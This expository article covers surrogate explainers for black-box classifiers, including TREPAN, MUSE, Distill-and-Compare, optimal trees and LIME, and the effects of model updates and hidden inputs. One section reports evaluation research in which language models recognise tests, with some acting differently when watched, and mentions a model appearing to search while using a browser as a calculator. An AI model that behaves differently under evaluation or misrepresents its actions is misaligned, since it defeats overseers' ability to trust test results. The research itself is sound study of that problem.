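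**Updates.** Providers also change models without changing their names. In August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol while some of its products still used the July versions, and it distinguished them by month of release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) documents an update to both models on 7 October, and OpenAI's list of safety documents, *Deployment safety*, shows another for GPT-6 Luna on 29 October. An update that changes 10% of a two-class black box's answers can lower an explainer's fidelity from 95% to 85%. Fidelity stays at 95% if half of the changed answers now match the explainer's.

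Where the provider allows it, the analyst can avoid this by using one dated version throughout. Suzuki's results suggest recording the service and settings too, since the model's name alone does not identify what the analyst tested. The analyst should also record the wording of the request. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* reports that rephrasing the instructions without changing their meaning lowered agreement on outcomes from at least 0.91 to 0.68 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing the label names with neutral codes lowered it to 0.57.

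The drawback of fixing the version is that the explainer will still describe the old classifier if customers are moved to a newer one. An analyst can detect such a move by sending the same control instances to the customers' version every week and checking whether the answers change. An unstable black box changes a few answers even without an update, so the analyst needs to know its usual rate of change before treating a higher rate as a sign of an update.

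### Inputs the analyst cannot see

Suppose a bank approves a loan only if the applicant already has savings with it. The analyst's records show each applicant's age but not their savings. Among 100 applicants, the two are related:

| Age | Has savings: approved | No savings: refused |
|---|---|---|
| Over 40 | 40 | 10 |
| 40 or under | 10 | 40 |

The best explainer the analyst can fit uses age in place of savings. It approves everyone over 40 and refuses everyone else, with a fidelity of 80%. Its readers would suspect the bank of using a rule about age. The classifier contains no such rule, although approval rates do differ between the age groups.

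If savings were unrelated to age, and 25 applicants fell in each cell of the table, the bank would approve half of each age group. No explainer based on age could then exceed 50% fidelity, and the bank's decisions would look random. In both cases the ceiling follows the same formula as for unstable answers, which is the share of the most common answer among applicants with identical records, averaged over all applicants.

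A log of past decisions can't show whether different answers for identical records come from a hidden input or from randomness, but new queries often can. The analyst resubmits two applicants who have identical visible records but received different answers, several times each. If each applicant keeps getting the same answer as before, chance is not the cause, and the black box is probably using information missing from the records. An analyst with only a log can try the statistical test for missing features from *Distill-and-Compare*.

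The analyst can test whether age is only standing in for something else by resubmitting real customers' applications with only the age changed. If the bank still looks up their savings, no answer will change. Invented applicants are less helpful because they have no savings for the bank to find, so it refuses them all. An explainer that always outputs "refuse" therefore has 100% fidelity on the invented applicants but only 50% on the real ones.

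Sometimes the feature that stands in for another is the one that matters to the public. Guidotti and colleagues describe a program that St George's Hospital Medical School in London used to screen applicants in the 1970s and 1980s. The program received no information about ethnicity, but it lowered the chances of women and ethnic minorities by using surnames and places of birth. An explainer fitted to records that included ethnicity but not surnames or birthplaces might well have split on ethnicity. That split would have misrepresented the program's inputs but correctly identified a group it disadvantaged.

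Language models in commercial products usually receive a hidden input of this kind along with the user's message. This is the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked how often several OpenAI models misbehaved in ChatGPT conversations. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was in use, when users would have seen the same model name throughout, than between one model and the next. They caution that OpenAI changed the system prompt and made other adjustments during these periods, which may explain part of the variation.

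### Answers under test and in use

A black box may also respond differently to a probe than to a real case, sometimes simply because the test system differs slightly from the live one. Williams and colleagues tried to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave by giving it real conversations from an earlier model's users and recording its next reply. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate they later observed. The largest error was for a behaviour in which the model used a web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the live system, and estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect copy of the live system.

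Some language models can also tell tests from ordinary use. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real users. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions. When the researchers tested the model by replaying real conversations, it classified 5.12% of those transcripts as tests, about the same as for real use.

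Models sometimes write, unprompted, that they suspect they are being tested. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. OpenAI's report on the tests of GPT-6 Astra includes results from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that looked for deception and sabotage. The model's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about how the model would behave elsewhere. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising tests, according to a summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) of highlights from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Counts based on what models write may understate how often they recognise tests, since a model can recognise a test without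 mentioning it.

These evaluations don't show that the model would label cases differently when it recognises a test, and none of them used it as a simple classifier of loans or documents. But a probing set can be easy to recognise. Thousands of applications in one format, spread evenly over every age and income, look little like a bank's normal business. A developer can also build a classifier to answer probes differently from real cases.

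An analyst with a log of real decisions can resubmit the logged cases as probes to test whether the black box treats probes differently. If the black box normally gives the same answer to a repeated case 90.5% of the time, about 905 of 1,000 resubmitted cases should match the log, and chance alone will rarely move that number by more than 20. If only 850 match, the black box is treating the probes differently, but the cause could be an update, a hidden input or detection of the test. A close match is evidence of consistent treatment only for cases like those in the log. An invented 20-year-old with an income of 200,000, for example, has no real decision to compare with.

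## Decision trees, rules and additive models as global explainers

After collecting the black box's predictions, the analyst must choose a form for the explainer and a method for fitting it. For global explainers, researchers have mostly used decision trees, if-then rules and additive models, which sum a separate contribution from each feature. The form matters because a pattern that takes one line in one form may take dozens in another. The fitting method also matters because the usual algorithms can fail to find a short explainer that matches the black box well.

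### TREPAN

TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1996, is the classic example of a tree fitted to a neural network's answers. It took a trained network and the network's training data, and relabelled the data with the network's own predictions. The tree began as a single leaf that gave every instance the same answer. TREPAN then turned leaves into questions one at a time, always picking the leaf with the largest value of

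reach × (1 − fidelity)

Here reach is the estimated share of all instances that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. The score is therefore the share of all instances that arrive at the leaf and on which the tree and the network disagree, which is the most that further questions there could add to overall fidelity. A leaf that receives 60% of instances and matches the network on 95% of them scores 0.03. A leaf that receives 10% and matches on 60% scores 0.04, so TREPAN would expand it first. Other tree algorithms of the time finished one branch before starting the next, which wastes questions if the analyst wants a small tree.

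TREPAN used at least 1,000 instances to choose each question. If it had fewer, it generated extra instances that met every condition on the path to the leaf, such as "over 50" and "high blood pressure", and the network labelled them. TREPAN drew each feature's value separately, from that feature's distribution in the training data.

The questions could combine several conditions in an *m*-of-*n* test, which is passed when at least *m* of the *n* conditions hold, for example at least two of "steady job", "no missed payment" and "owns a home". A tree with one condition per question needs five questions to express the same test. TREPAN built these tests by starting with the best single condition and adding others, each time either keeping *m* the same or raising it by one.

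TREPAN stopped splitting a leaf when the network seemed to give the same answer for nearly all instances reaching that leaf. In the experiments, it kept querying the network until there was less than a 5% chance that the most common answer's share was below 95%. If every instance drawn gets the same answer, 59 instances are enough, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The tree also stopped growing once it had 15 questions.

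Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four datasets. For comparison, they used C4.5, a standard tree-learning program, to fit trees to the true outcomes.

| Dataset | Examples | Network's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | TREPAN's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| Gene promoters | 468 | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 20,000 | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
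| Congressional votes | 435 | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees predicted the true outcomes better than C4.5's on every dataset, although the difference on gene promoters was not statistically significant. The *m*-of-*n* tests account for only part of the gain. On heart disease, another algorithm that used such tests but learned from the true outcomes reached 74.6%, compared with TREPAN's 81.8%. Most of the improvement on that dataset probably came from the network's labels and the extra instances.

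The fidelity figures differ more than they appear to once the models' accuracies are taken into account. On heart disease, a tree and a network with these accuracies would agree on about 72% of patients if their mistakes were unrelated. They agreed on 94.1%, so the tree had captured much of the network's particular behaviour. On gene promoters, the same calculation gives about 81%, and the actual agreement was only 85.7%.

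TREPAN's trees were also small. On protein-coding DNA they averaged 10 questions, compared with 155 for C4.5, although those 10 questions contained 36 conditions in total. Craven and Shavlik measured readability by these counts and did not test the trees on readers. The networks were small too, with at most 40 units in a single hidden layer. In his thesis, Craven later applied TREPAN to ensembles of networks and to networks that predicted exchange rates or controlled elevators.

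### Growing trees from a fitted distribution

Drawing each feature separately produces combinations that real data rarely contain. Bastani and colleagues' 2017 method also draws new instances for every branch, but from a model of how the features vary together. The model is a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. Features are independent within a cluster, but patients in one cluster can be both older and higher in cholesterol than those in another, so the mixture can represent a link between age and cholesterol.

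To draw a patient for the branch "over 50 with high cholesterol", the algorithm calculates how much of each cluster lies within those limits and picks a cluster with probability proportional to that amount. It then draws each feature from the part of that cluster's bell curve that lies within the limits.

Bastani and colleagues used the method to explain a random forest that predicted diabetes from 384 features. In one odd branch, the resulting tree classified patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they had a fungal nail infection or any of several other diagnoses, and as high risk otherwise.

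A physician told the researchers that these diagnoses have no known connection with diabetes. The physician suggested that patients with such a diagnosis had probably seen a doctor in the past year, who may have advised them on lowering their risk. A hospital that relied on the forest might stop giving preventive care to patients who needed it. Bastani and colleagues confirmed that the forest itself showed this effect. A ranking of features by their overall influence on the forest would not have revealed this effect, because none of the diagnoses in that branch was in the top 40.

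This is good evidence that a tree can lead people to a real flaw in a black box. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, a shorter account of the method, argue that in general a good enough approximation will reflect the complex model's statistical properties. The researchers in the diabetes case did not have to rely on that argument, because they could test the suspicious branch on the forest.

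They also asked 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning to answer questions using either the tree or a rule list, in which each rule applies only if no earlier rule does. One question asked which rules were relevant to patients taking arthritis medication, and 65% of the students got it right, compared with 91% for the corresponding question about the tree. Overall, the students were more accurate with the tree even though it was much larger.

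Like TREPAN, the algorithm is greedy. At each leaf it picks the question that gives the largest immediate improvement, and it never revisits earlier choices. Even with unlimited instances, the tree it builds can be much worse than the best tree of the same size.

Suppose a black box flags a card payment if the card is foreign or the buyer is abroad, but not both. All four combinations are equally common, so it flags half of all payments. The black box does not use the amount, but 60% of flagged payments and 40% of the others happen to be large. The amount has no other connection with the card or the buyer.

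Knowing only that the card is foreign, or only that the buyer is abroad, leaves the chance of a flag at 50%. Knowing only that the payment is large raises it to 60%. A greedy algorithm therefore splits on the amount first. After that, neither of the other features helps on its own, so the algorithm stops. Its tree has a fidelity of 60% and uses only the amount, the one feature the black box does not use. A tree that splits on the card, and then on the buyer's location in each branch, matches every prediction with three splits.

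### Rules for subgroups that the user selects

A tree that never mentions smoking is little help to a doctor who wants to know what a model predicts for smokers. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) introduces MUSE, a method that lets the user choose the features that divide the explanation into parts. MUSE produces rules on two levels. An outer condition describes a subgroup, such as people who smoke and don't exercise, and inner rules describe the black box's predictions within it. If the user names features, MUSE builds the outer conditions only from those.

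MUSE starts from a dataset that the black box has labelled and collects candidate conditions that hold for at least 1% of the instances. It then searches for a set of rules with a high score. The score rises with the number of instances the rules cover and falls with each disagreement with the black box, each condition in the rules, and each instance to which two rules apply. It also falls when the same feature appears in both an outer condition and an inner rule. In the experiments, an explanation could have at most 20 rules and five subgroups.

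The penalty for overlap is necessary because the rules have no order. Readers can consult one rule without reading the others, but two rules may then give the same person different predictions. In the experiments, overlap was 1% to 2%, and the rules covered 95% to 98% of instances. If no rule covers an instance, MUSE assigns it the label that the black box most often gives to uncovered instances.

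Finding the best set of rules is computationally hard, so MUSE uses a local search that guarantees about a fifth of the highest possible score. An empty set of rules also meets this guarantee if the terms in the score have similar weights, because the score consists largely of fixed amounts from which MUSE subtracts penalties. The experimental results are more informative. For a five-layer neural network that diagnosed depression, MUSE's rules reached about 80% fidelity with an average of 10 conditions per rule, while the competing methods needed at least 20.

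Lakkaraju and colleagues also tested whether people could use the rules. They gave each of 33 participants either MUSE explanations without user-selected features or one of two earlier kinds of rule-based explanation. Another 11 participants answered the same questions using explanations built around the features in each question.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
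| MUSE, features selected to suit the question | 98.3% | 78 seconds |
| MUSE, no features selected | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
| Unordered rules | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
| Ordered rule list | 83.7% | 369 seconds |

The groups were small, but halving the time is a large effect. The researchers marked the answers against the explanation rather than the neural network, so the study shows that people could read the rules quickly, but not that what they learned was true of the network. The study also assumed that users would select the right features for their question.

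If a doctor selects smoking as a feature, the explanation will divide patients by smoking even if the black box ignores it. The doctor has to compare the inner rules for smokers and non-smokers, because only a difference between them suggests that smoking matters to the predictions.

### Comparing two additive models

A fitted tree or set of rules describes the black box's predictions but does not show which of them are surprising. To audit a log of past risk scores with Distill-and-Compare, Tan and colleagues fit one readable model to the scores and another to the true outcomes, using the same people and features for both. They then look for places where the two models differ.

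Two trees are hard to compare because they may ask different questions in a different order. Tan and colleagues therefore use additive models, which have the form

prediction = *h*₀ + *h*₁(*x*₁) + *h*₂(*x*₂) + …

Each *h* is a curve that shows how much one feature adds to the prediction at each of its values. To compare the two models, the analyst subtracts one curve from the other. If the model of the scores adds less for age 19 than the model of the outcomes does, the score seems to understate the risk for 19-year-olds. Tan and colleagues also calculate a confidence interval for each difference, so that readers don't mistake noise for a real difference.

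The subtraction makes sense only if both models use the same scale. For example, a Chicago police risk score was almost unrelated to outcomes when it was below 350, but rose steeply with them above that. Tan and colleagues first transformed such scores so that equal steps in the score meant equal changes in risk.

A plain additive model cannot describe the card payments above. A foreign card makes a flag more likely for a buyer at home and less likely for one abroad, so its average contribution is zero. The analyst can add curves for pairs of features, which solve this problem but give the reader more to study.

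The Chicago data were a useful test of the method because the police had said that their score used only eight of the 16 features. The model fitted to the scores gave weight to those eight and none to the others, which included race and sex. The model fitted to outcomes did give weight to the other eight. So the method can show that a score ignores a feature even when that feature helps to predict outcomes, at least if the data contain everything the score uses.

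The results for COMPAS, the US re-arrest score, were more complicated:

- The two models agreed on the effect of earlier offences.
- They agreed on age between 20 and 70. COMPAS gave 18- and 19-year-olds low scores, although the model of outcomes put the risk highest for young people. The models also differed for people over 70.
- COMPAS scored African Americans as higher risk, and white people as lower risk, than the outcomes warranted. Tan and colleagues warn that the outcomes may themselves reflect discrimination.
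- COMPAS scored women as higher risk than the outcomes warranted, and men as lower.

Tan and colleagues treat these differences as clues, since they could have several causes. The low scores for teenagers, for example, may reflect a formula too simple to capture how youth combines with other features. When they added pairs of features to their own model, they found that very young age interacted strongly with sex, the seriousness of the charge and the length of stay. Another possible cause is the small number of teenagers in the data.

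Missing features are another possible cause. In the test for them described earlier, the correlation between the two models' errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS, which is small but clearly above zero. For the three other scores in the study, it was zero or very close to it.

The fit to the scores supports the same conclusion. On COMPAS's scale of 1 to 10, the additive model's typical error was 2.0 points. If the scores were spread evenly over the scale, always guessing the average would give a typical error of 2.9, so the model captured only part of what determines the score. A random forest did no better, which suggests that the additive form did not cause the error. A shortage of records does not explain it either, since adding 3,000 people reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98.

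This especially weakens the finding about race. In the Chicago data, race received no weight when all the features used by the score were present. In the COMPAS data, race may stand in for a missing feature, as age stood in for savings in the earlier bank example. The comparison still suggests that people of different races with otherwise similar records received different scores, but it does not show that COMPAS takes race as an input.

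### Searching for the best tree

Greedy algorithms became standard because checking every possible tree seemed impractical. With 20 yes/no features, about 758 million trees ask three questions on every path. But a solver doesn't have to check them one by one. Once it fixes the first question, it can find the best subtree for each of the two resulting groups separately, as *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) explains. The same is true one level down.

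For the 20 features, the solver then has to compare 18 possible final questions in each of 1,520 groups, or 27,360 options. Half of the groups are duplicates, because asking about income and then employment produces the same groups as asking in the opposite order. The solver can store the result for one and reuse it for the other. It can also abandon any partial tree that cannot beat the best one found so far. For instance, if the penalty for another question is larger than the total penalty for the disagreements in a group, splitting that group further cannot improve the tree.

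For the card payments, such a solver finds the three-question tree with 100% fidelity that a greedy algorithm misses. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that analysts can use existing solvers unchanged by replacing the true outcomes with the black box's answers, but they report no experiments on this. They note that several studies of ordinary tree learning found optimal trees to be a few percentage points more accurate than greedy ones on new data. The gain for explainers could be larger or smaller.

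The search becomes slow with many features, or with numerical features that have many possible thresholds. SPLIT, the method in the 2025 paper, therefore searches exhaustively only for the questions near the root and chooses those near the leaves greedily. An optimal tree is optimal only for a given probing set and penalty, so a different mix of instances can produce a different tree.

Some solvers can also list all the trees that score almost as well as the best one. For the earlier black box that requires both a high income and long employment, suppose 80% of applicants have a high income and, independently, 80% have long employment. A tree that uses only income then has 84% fidelity, and so does one that uses only employment. Seeing both trees shows an analyst that the choice between them is arbitrary. With only the income tree, the analyst may tell customers that the decision depends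 only on income. Such lists can quickly become too long to read or even to compute in full. Vidal and Ferry describe faster methods that recover most of a list, or produce its best trees first.

A tree can also leave some cases to the black box. In *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026), each leaf either gives its own answer or passes its cases to the black box, with a fixed penalty per case passed on. Suppose 100 cases reach a leaf, where the tree's best answer would be wrong for 12 and the black box is wrong for 5. Passing them on is worthwhile if the penalty is below 0.07 errors per case. The solver counts errors against the true outcomes because the tree is meant to make decisions, not to explain the black box. Readers see the rule behind each answer the tree gives, so fidelity is not a concern there, but they get no explanation for the cases it passes on.

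### Turning an ensemble into a single tree

If the black box is an ensemble of decision trees and the analyst can inspect the trees, a single tree can reproduce the ensemble's predictions on every possible input. The simplest way to build one is to attach a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of those copies, and so on. Each path then passes through all the trees, and its final leaf gives the result of their vote. This tree is usually enormous, so the difficult part is finding the smallest tree that makes the same predictions.

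Vidal and Schiffer's *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) gives an algorithm for finding the smallest decision tree equivalent to a tree ensemble and proves that the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known efficient solution. The proof turns a logical formula with *k* clauses into an ensemble of 2*k* − 1 trees. *k* of the trees each check one clause, predicting "true" if a given setting of the formula's yes/no variables satisfies it, and the other *k* − 1 always predict "false". A majority is *k* votes, so the ensemble predicts "true" only if every clause is satisfied. If no setting satisfies the formula, the smallest equivalent tree is a single leaf that predicts "false". A fast way to find the smallest tree would therefore also be a fast way to determine whether any such formula can be satisfied.

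*Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) reports that the exact algorithm's running time eventually grows exponentially with the number of features. Vidal and Schiffer also offer a faster method whose trees match the ensemble exactly but may be larger than necessary. The smallest tree never needs to be deeper than the combined depth of the ensemble's trees, but some ensembles do require that depth. For 100 trees of depth 5, the limit is 500 questions on one path, too many for anyone to read as an explanation.

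An analyst who can only submit queries would have to try every input to get the same guarantee, because the tree and the ensemble could differ on a single one. With access to the ensemble's trees, a solver can search for such an input directly. Vidal and Ferry describe a related method that removes trees from an ensemble, searches for an input on which the smaller ensemble gives a different answer, and corrects the smaller ensemble until no such input remains. The search supplies the counterexamples that Angluin's method for learning rules needs and that a black box does not provide. The result is still an ensemble, though, and may not be readable.

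An analyst may also not need the single tree to match the ensemble exactly on every input. Vidal and Ferry note that it can instead match the ensemble only in regions that contain data. The tree would then not need questions to handle unrealistic cases, such as 20-year-olds with 30 years of employment.

### Asking questions of a fitted tree

Even a readable tree can be awkward to use. To find out what a rejected applicant would have to change, a reader has to compare the applicant's path with every path that leads to approval, and rule out impossible changes such as becoming younger. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents software that does this automatically. The software converts each path into a list of conditions, combines these with conditions from the user, and returns the combinations whose conditions can all be true at once.

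The user can leave some of a person's features unspecified. For the two-question loan tree from the eight applicants, a user could enter "steady job" and leave out the payment record. The software would return "repay" for applicants without a missed payment and "default" for those with one. Users can also require that some features stay fixed, ask for the smallest change that alters the prediction, or compare two trees, such as those fitted before and after an update.

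In one example, State and colleagues fitted a tree with up to three questions per path to a complex model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. They asked what would change the prediction for a man whom the model placed above that level. They kept his race, sex, type of employer and education fixed and did not allow his age to decrease. According to the tree, the prediction would fall below $50,000 if his capital gains were at most $4,243.50 and his capital losses stayed at or below $1,805.

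This answer comes from the tree, so REASONX can check it against the black box. It generates up to 10,000 imaginary people who meet the conditions and counts how often the black box gives the predicted answer (here, 99.8% of the time). This check tests the specific answer the user received, so it is more useful than a single figure for the whole tree. But it samples evenly from the allowed range and ignores links between features, so the rate could differ for real people who meet the same conditions. It also requires fixed values for features such as race or type of employer.

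The quality of the answers still depends on how closely the tree matches the complex model. Across five datasets on credit and income, trees of this size gave the same prediction as the complex model on 77% to 98% of held-out instances. On the income data, allowing five questions per path instead of three raised fidelity from 92.1% to 94.8% but made the rules longer.

Users can also set a minimum fidelity for the leaf that supplies an answer. On the income data, raising the minimum from 80% to 95% increased the average precision of the rules from 96.4% to 97.9%, but reduced the share of people for whom REASONX returned a rule from 81% to 70%. State and colleagues have not yet tested the software with users, so it is unknown how easily people can turn their questions into conditions.

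## Explaining a single decision from answers to nearby instances

A tree with 95% fidelity disagrees with the black box about one applicant in 20, so it may be wrong about the applicant who asks why the bank refused a loan. The analyst can instead fit a local explainer, which has to match the black box only for instances similar to that applicant. The steps are the same as for a global explainer, except that the analyst builds the probing set around one instance.

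Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) explain in *Understanding surrogate explanations* that a simple model may reach high fidelity in a small region because a straight line can follow a short stretch of a strongly curved decision boundary, though not the whole boundary. They add that an explanation for a very small region is not much use, because it holds for hardly anyone except the applicant.

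### LIME

The best-known local explainer is LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it, and Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted more than 21,000 papers that had cited it by January 2025. For a text or a photograph, LIME works as follows:

1. Divide the instance into parts that people can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
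2. Make altered copies, each with a random selection of parts deleted or greyed out.
3. Query the black box with each copy and record the probability it gives to the class of interest.
4. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum that uses only a few of the parts.

A table of numbers has no parts to delete, so LIME draws new values for the features instead. In each case it looks for the explainer *c* that minimises

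Σ π(*z*) · (*b*(*z*) − *c*(*z*′))² + Ω(*c*)

The sum runs over all the altered copies. The symbols have these meanings:

- *z* is an altered copy in the form the black box accepts, and *z*′ is the same copy as a list of ones and zeros that records which parts remain.
- *b*(*z*) is the black box's probability for the copy, and *c*(*z*′) is the explainer's estimate of it.
- π(*z*) is the closeness weight, exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance between the copy and the original. The analyst sets σ, the width of the neighbourhood. An exact copy has a weight of 1, a copy at distance σ has 0.37, and a copy at distance 2σ has 0.02.
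- Ω(*c*) is zero if the explainer uses at most *K* parts and infinite if it uses more.

Finding the best *K* parts exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with the lasso, a standard technique that pushes small weights to zero. It then refits the weights of the chosen parts. In 2016, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree forest with 5,000 copies took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of an image network took about ten minutes.

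Suppose an applicant earns 40,000 and a bank's classifier estimates a 0.50 probability that they will repay. The analyst makes four copies of the application that differ only in income, then sets the width to 10,000.

| Income | Black box's probability of repayment | Closeness weight |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 30,000 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 40,000 (the applicant) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 50,000 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
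| 60,000 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

The explainer is a straight line. Because the incomes are evenly spaced around the applicant's, the slope of the best-fitting line is Σ*wdy* / Σ*wd*², where *w* is the weight, *d* the difference in income in units of 10,000, and *y* the black box's answer. The copies at 30,000 and 50,000 contribute 0.37 × (0.40 − 0.60), or −0.07, to the numerator. The copies at 20,000 and 60,000 contribute 0.018 × 2 × (0.90 − 0.10), or +0.03. The numerator is about −0.04 and the denominator is 0.88, so the slope is −0.05.

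The analyst would tell the applicant that another 10,000 of income lowers the predicted probability of repayment by 0.05. The probability does fall between 30,000 and 50,000, but by 0.10 per 10,000, twice as fast as the line. The two distant copies have weights of only 2%, yet they halve the slope because their answers differ so much and because distant points have more leverage on a line.

### Wolves and huskies

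Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on classifiers simple enough for them to know which features mattered. These were small decision trees and weighted sums that classified book and DVD reviews using at most ten words per review. LIME's explanations recovered over 90% of those words.

Ribeiro and colleagues' most famous experiment tested whether explanations help people notice a bad classifier. They deliberately trained a bad one to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

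Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions but no explanations. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier had misclassified a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed the patches that counted most towards each prediction, and answered the same questions. Three evaluators judged by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

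| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of it. The flaw also suited LIME, because snow fills whole patches that the method can grey out. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a flaw that LIME would miss. A classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro" responds to the colour of the whole image, and no selection of patches can show that.

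In another experiment, people without training in machine learning compared two classifiers that sorted texts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". One was right on 94.0% of the standard test data but only 57.3% of new web pages, partly because it had learned from words in message headers, such as "Posting". The other was right on 88.6% of the test data and 69.0% of the new pages. Explanations led most participants to choose the second classifier, even though the first scored higher on the standard test data.

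### What counts as nearby

The explanation of the loan decision depends on the width. If the analyst doubles it to 20,000, the middle pair of copies has weights of 0.78 and the distant pair has weights of 0.37. The slope becomes +0.10, so from the same five answers the analyst would now advise that a higher income helps. Both lines pass through 0.50 at the applicant's own income, so comparing them with the black box's answer for the applicant would not show which is better.

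The same effect occurs with real data. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) took 1,000 German credit records with 20 features, trained a random forest on 80% of them, and used LIME to explain its predictions for the rest. When they halved LIME's width, 20% of the coefficients in the explanations changed sign.

The analyst also has to choose how to measure distance. The units determine whether a copy of the applicant with 5,000 more in income is closer to the original than a copy who is three years older. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation removes the units, but it makes the answer depend on the population. If the bank started lending to students, a different copy could become the closer one.

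LIME's default settings define "nearby" very broadly. For tables, the software divides each numerical feature into four ranges and records only whether a copy falls in the same range as the original. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, give the copy's weight as exp(−*D*²/2σ²), where *D*² is the number of features on which it differs from the original. The default width σ is 0.75√*n* for *n* features. A copy that differs on every feature therefore has a weight of exp(−*n*/(1.125*n*)), or about 0.41 for any *n*, compared with 1 for a copy that matches on every feature.

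Garreau and von Luxburg also prove that, with enough altered copies, a feature that the black box never uses gets a weight of zero, and that if the black box is a weighted sum, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the true ones. However, the explanation depends only on which ranges the applicant falls into, so a small rise in income that crosses the edge of a range can change the explanation completely.

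An explanation fitted over a wide neighbourhood can miss how the classifier behaves near the applicant. Laugel and colleagues showed this with a standard test dataset, two interlocking crescents of points separated by a boundary that curves back and forth. They used LIME to explain the predictions for three points. The boundary ran in a different direction near each point, but LIME's three lines had similar slopes, close to the boundary's overall direction. The lines also agreed less well with the black box near the points than farther away.

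Narrowing the neighbourhood did not solve the problem. When Laugel and colleagues tuned LIME's width for the best results on four real datasets, average local fidelity changed by between −0.02 and +0.03. LIME still drew its copies from the whole range of the data, so few of them carried much weight when the width was narrow. Drawing the copies around the nearest point where the black box's answer changes raised fidelity by 0.10 to 0.18 compared with default LIME.

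This is a different definition of "nearby", and it suits an applicant who wants to know what could have changed the bank's decision. But the nearest point at which the applicant would have been approved might differ only in age, which the applicant cannot alter, while a slightly larger change in savings would also have led to approval. An explainer fitted around that nearest point might not mention savings.

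In *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) compared six methods and found general agreement that an explainer should describe the black box near the instance, but "no consensus on what this means". One of the six, Kernel SHAP, keeps some of the instance's features fixed, fills in the others from the data, and weights the results using a formula from game theory. For one person in a set of census records, its explanation conflicted with LIME's.

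Researchers still set the width by judgement. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses 0.1 to keep explanations local. *Green LIME* (2025) argues that a sensible width is difficult or impossible to specify without knowing the shape of the black box's boundary. A sharply curved boundary needs a narrow neighbourhood, but an analyst who knew the boundary's shape would have less need of an explanation.

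One practical answer is to report explanations for several widths. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi and colleagues fit explainers to increasingly large regions around the instance and plot how the coefficients change. In their example, one coefficient is negative in small regions and positive in large ones. An explanation fitted to only one region would not reveal that the feature's effect changes direction.

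### Errors close to the instance

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured how the fit changes with distance. The black box was a small neural network trained on 2,000 points in two crescents. Burger chose 50 points near the network's decision boundary, with predicted probabilities between 0.49 and 0.51. For each point, he generated 3,000 noisy copies, fitted a linear classifier to the network's predictions on them, and tested it on another 4,500 copies.

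| Distance from the instance | Share of test copies | Mean squared disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 |
| More than 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.0437 |
| All distances | 100% | 0.0536 |

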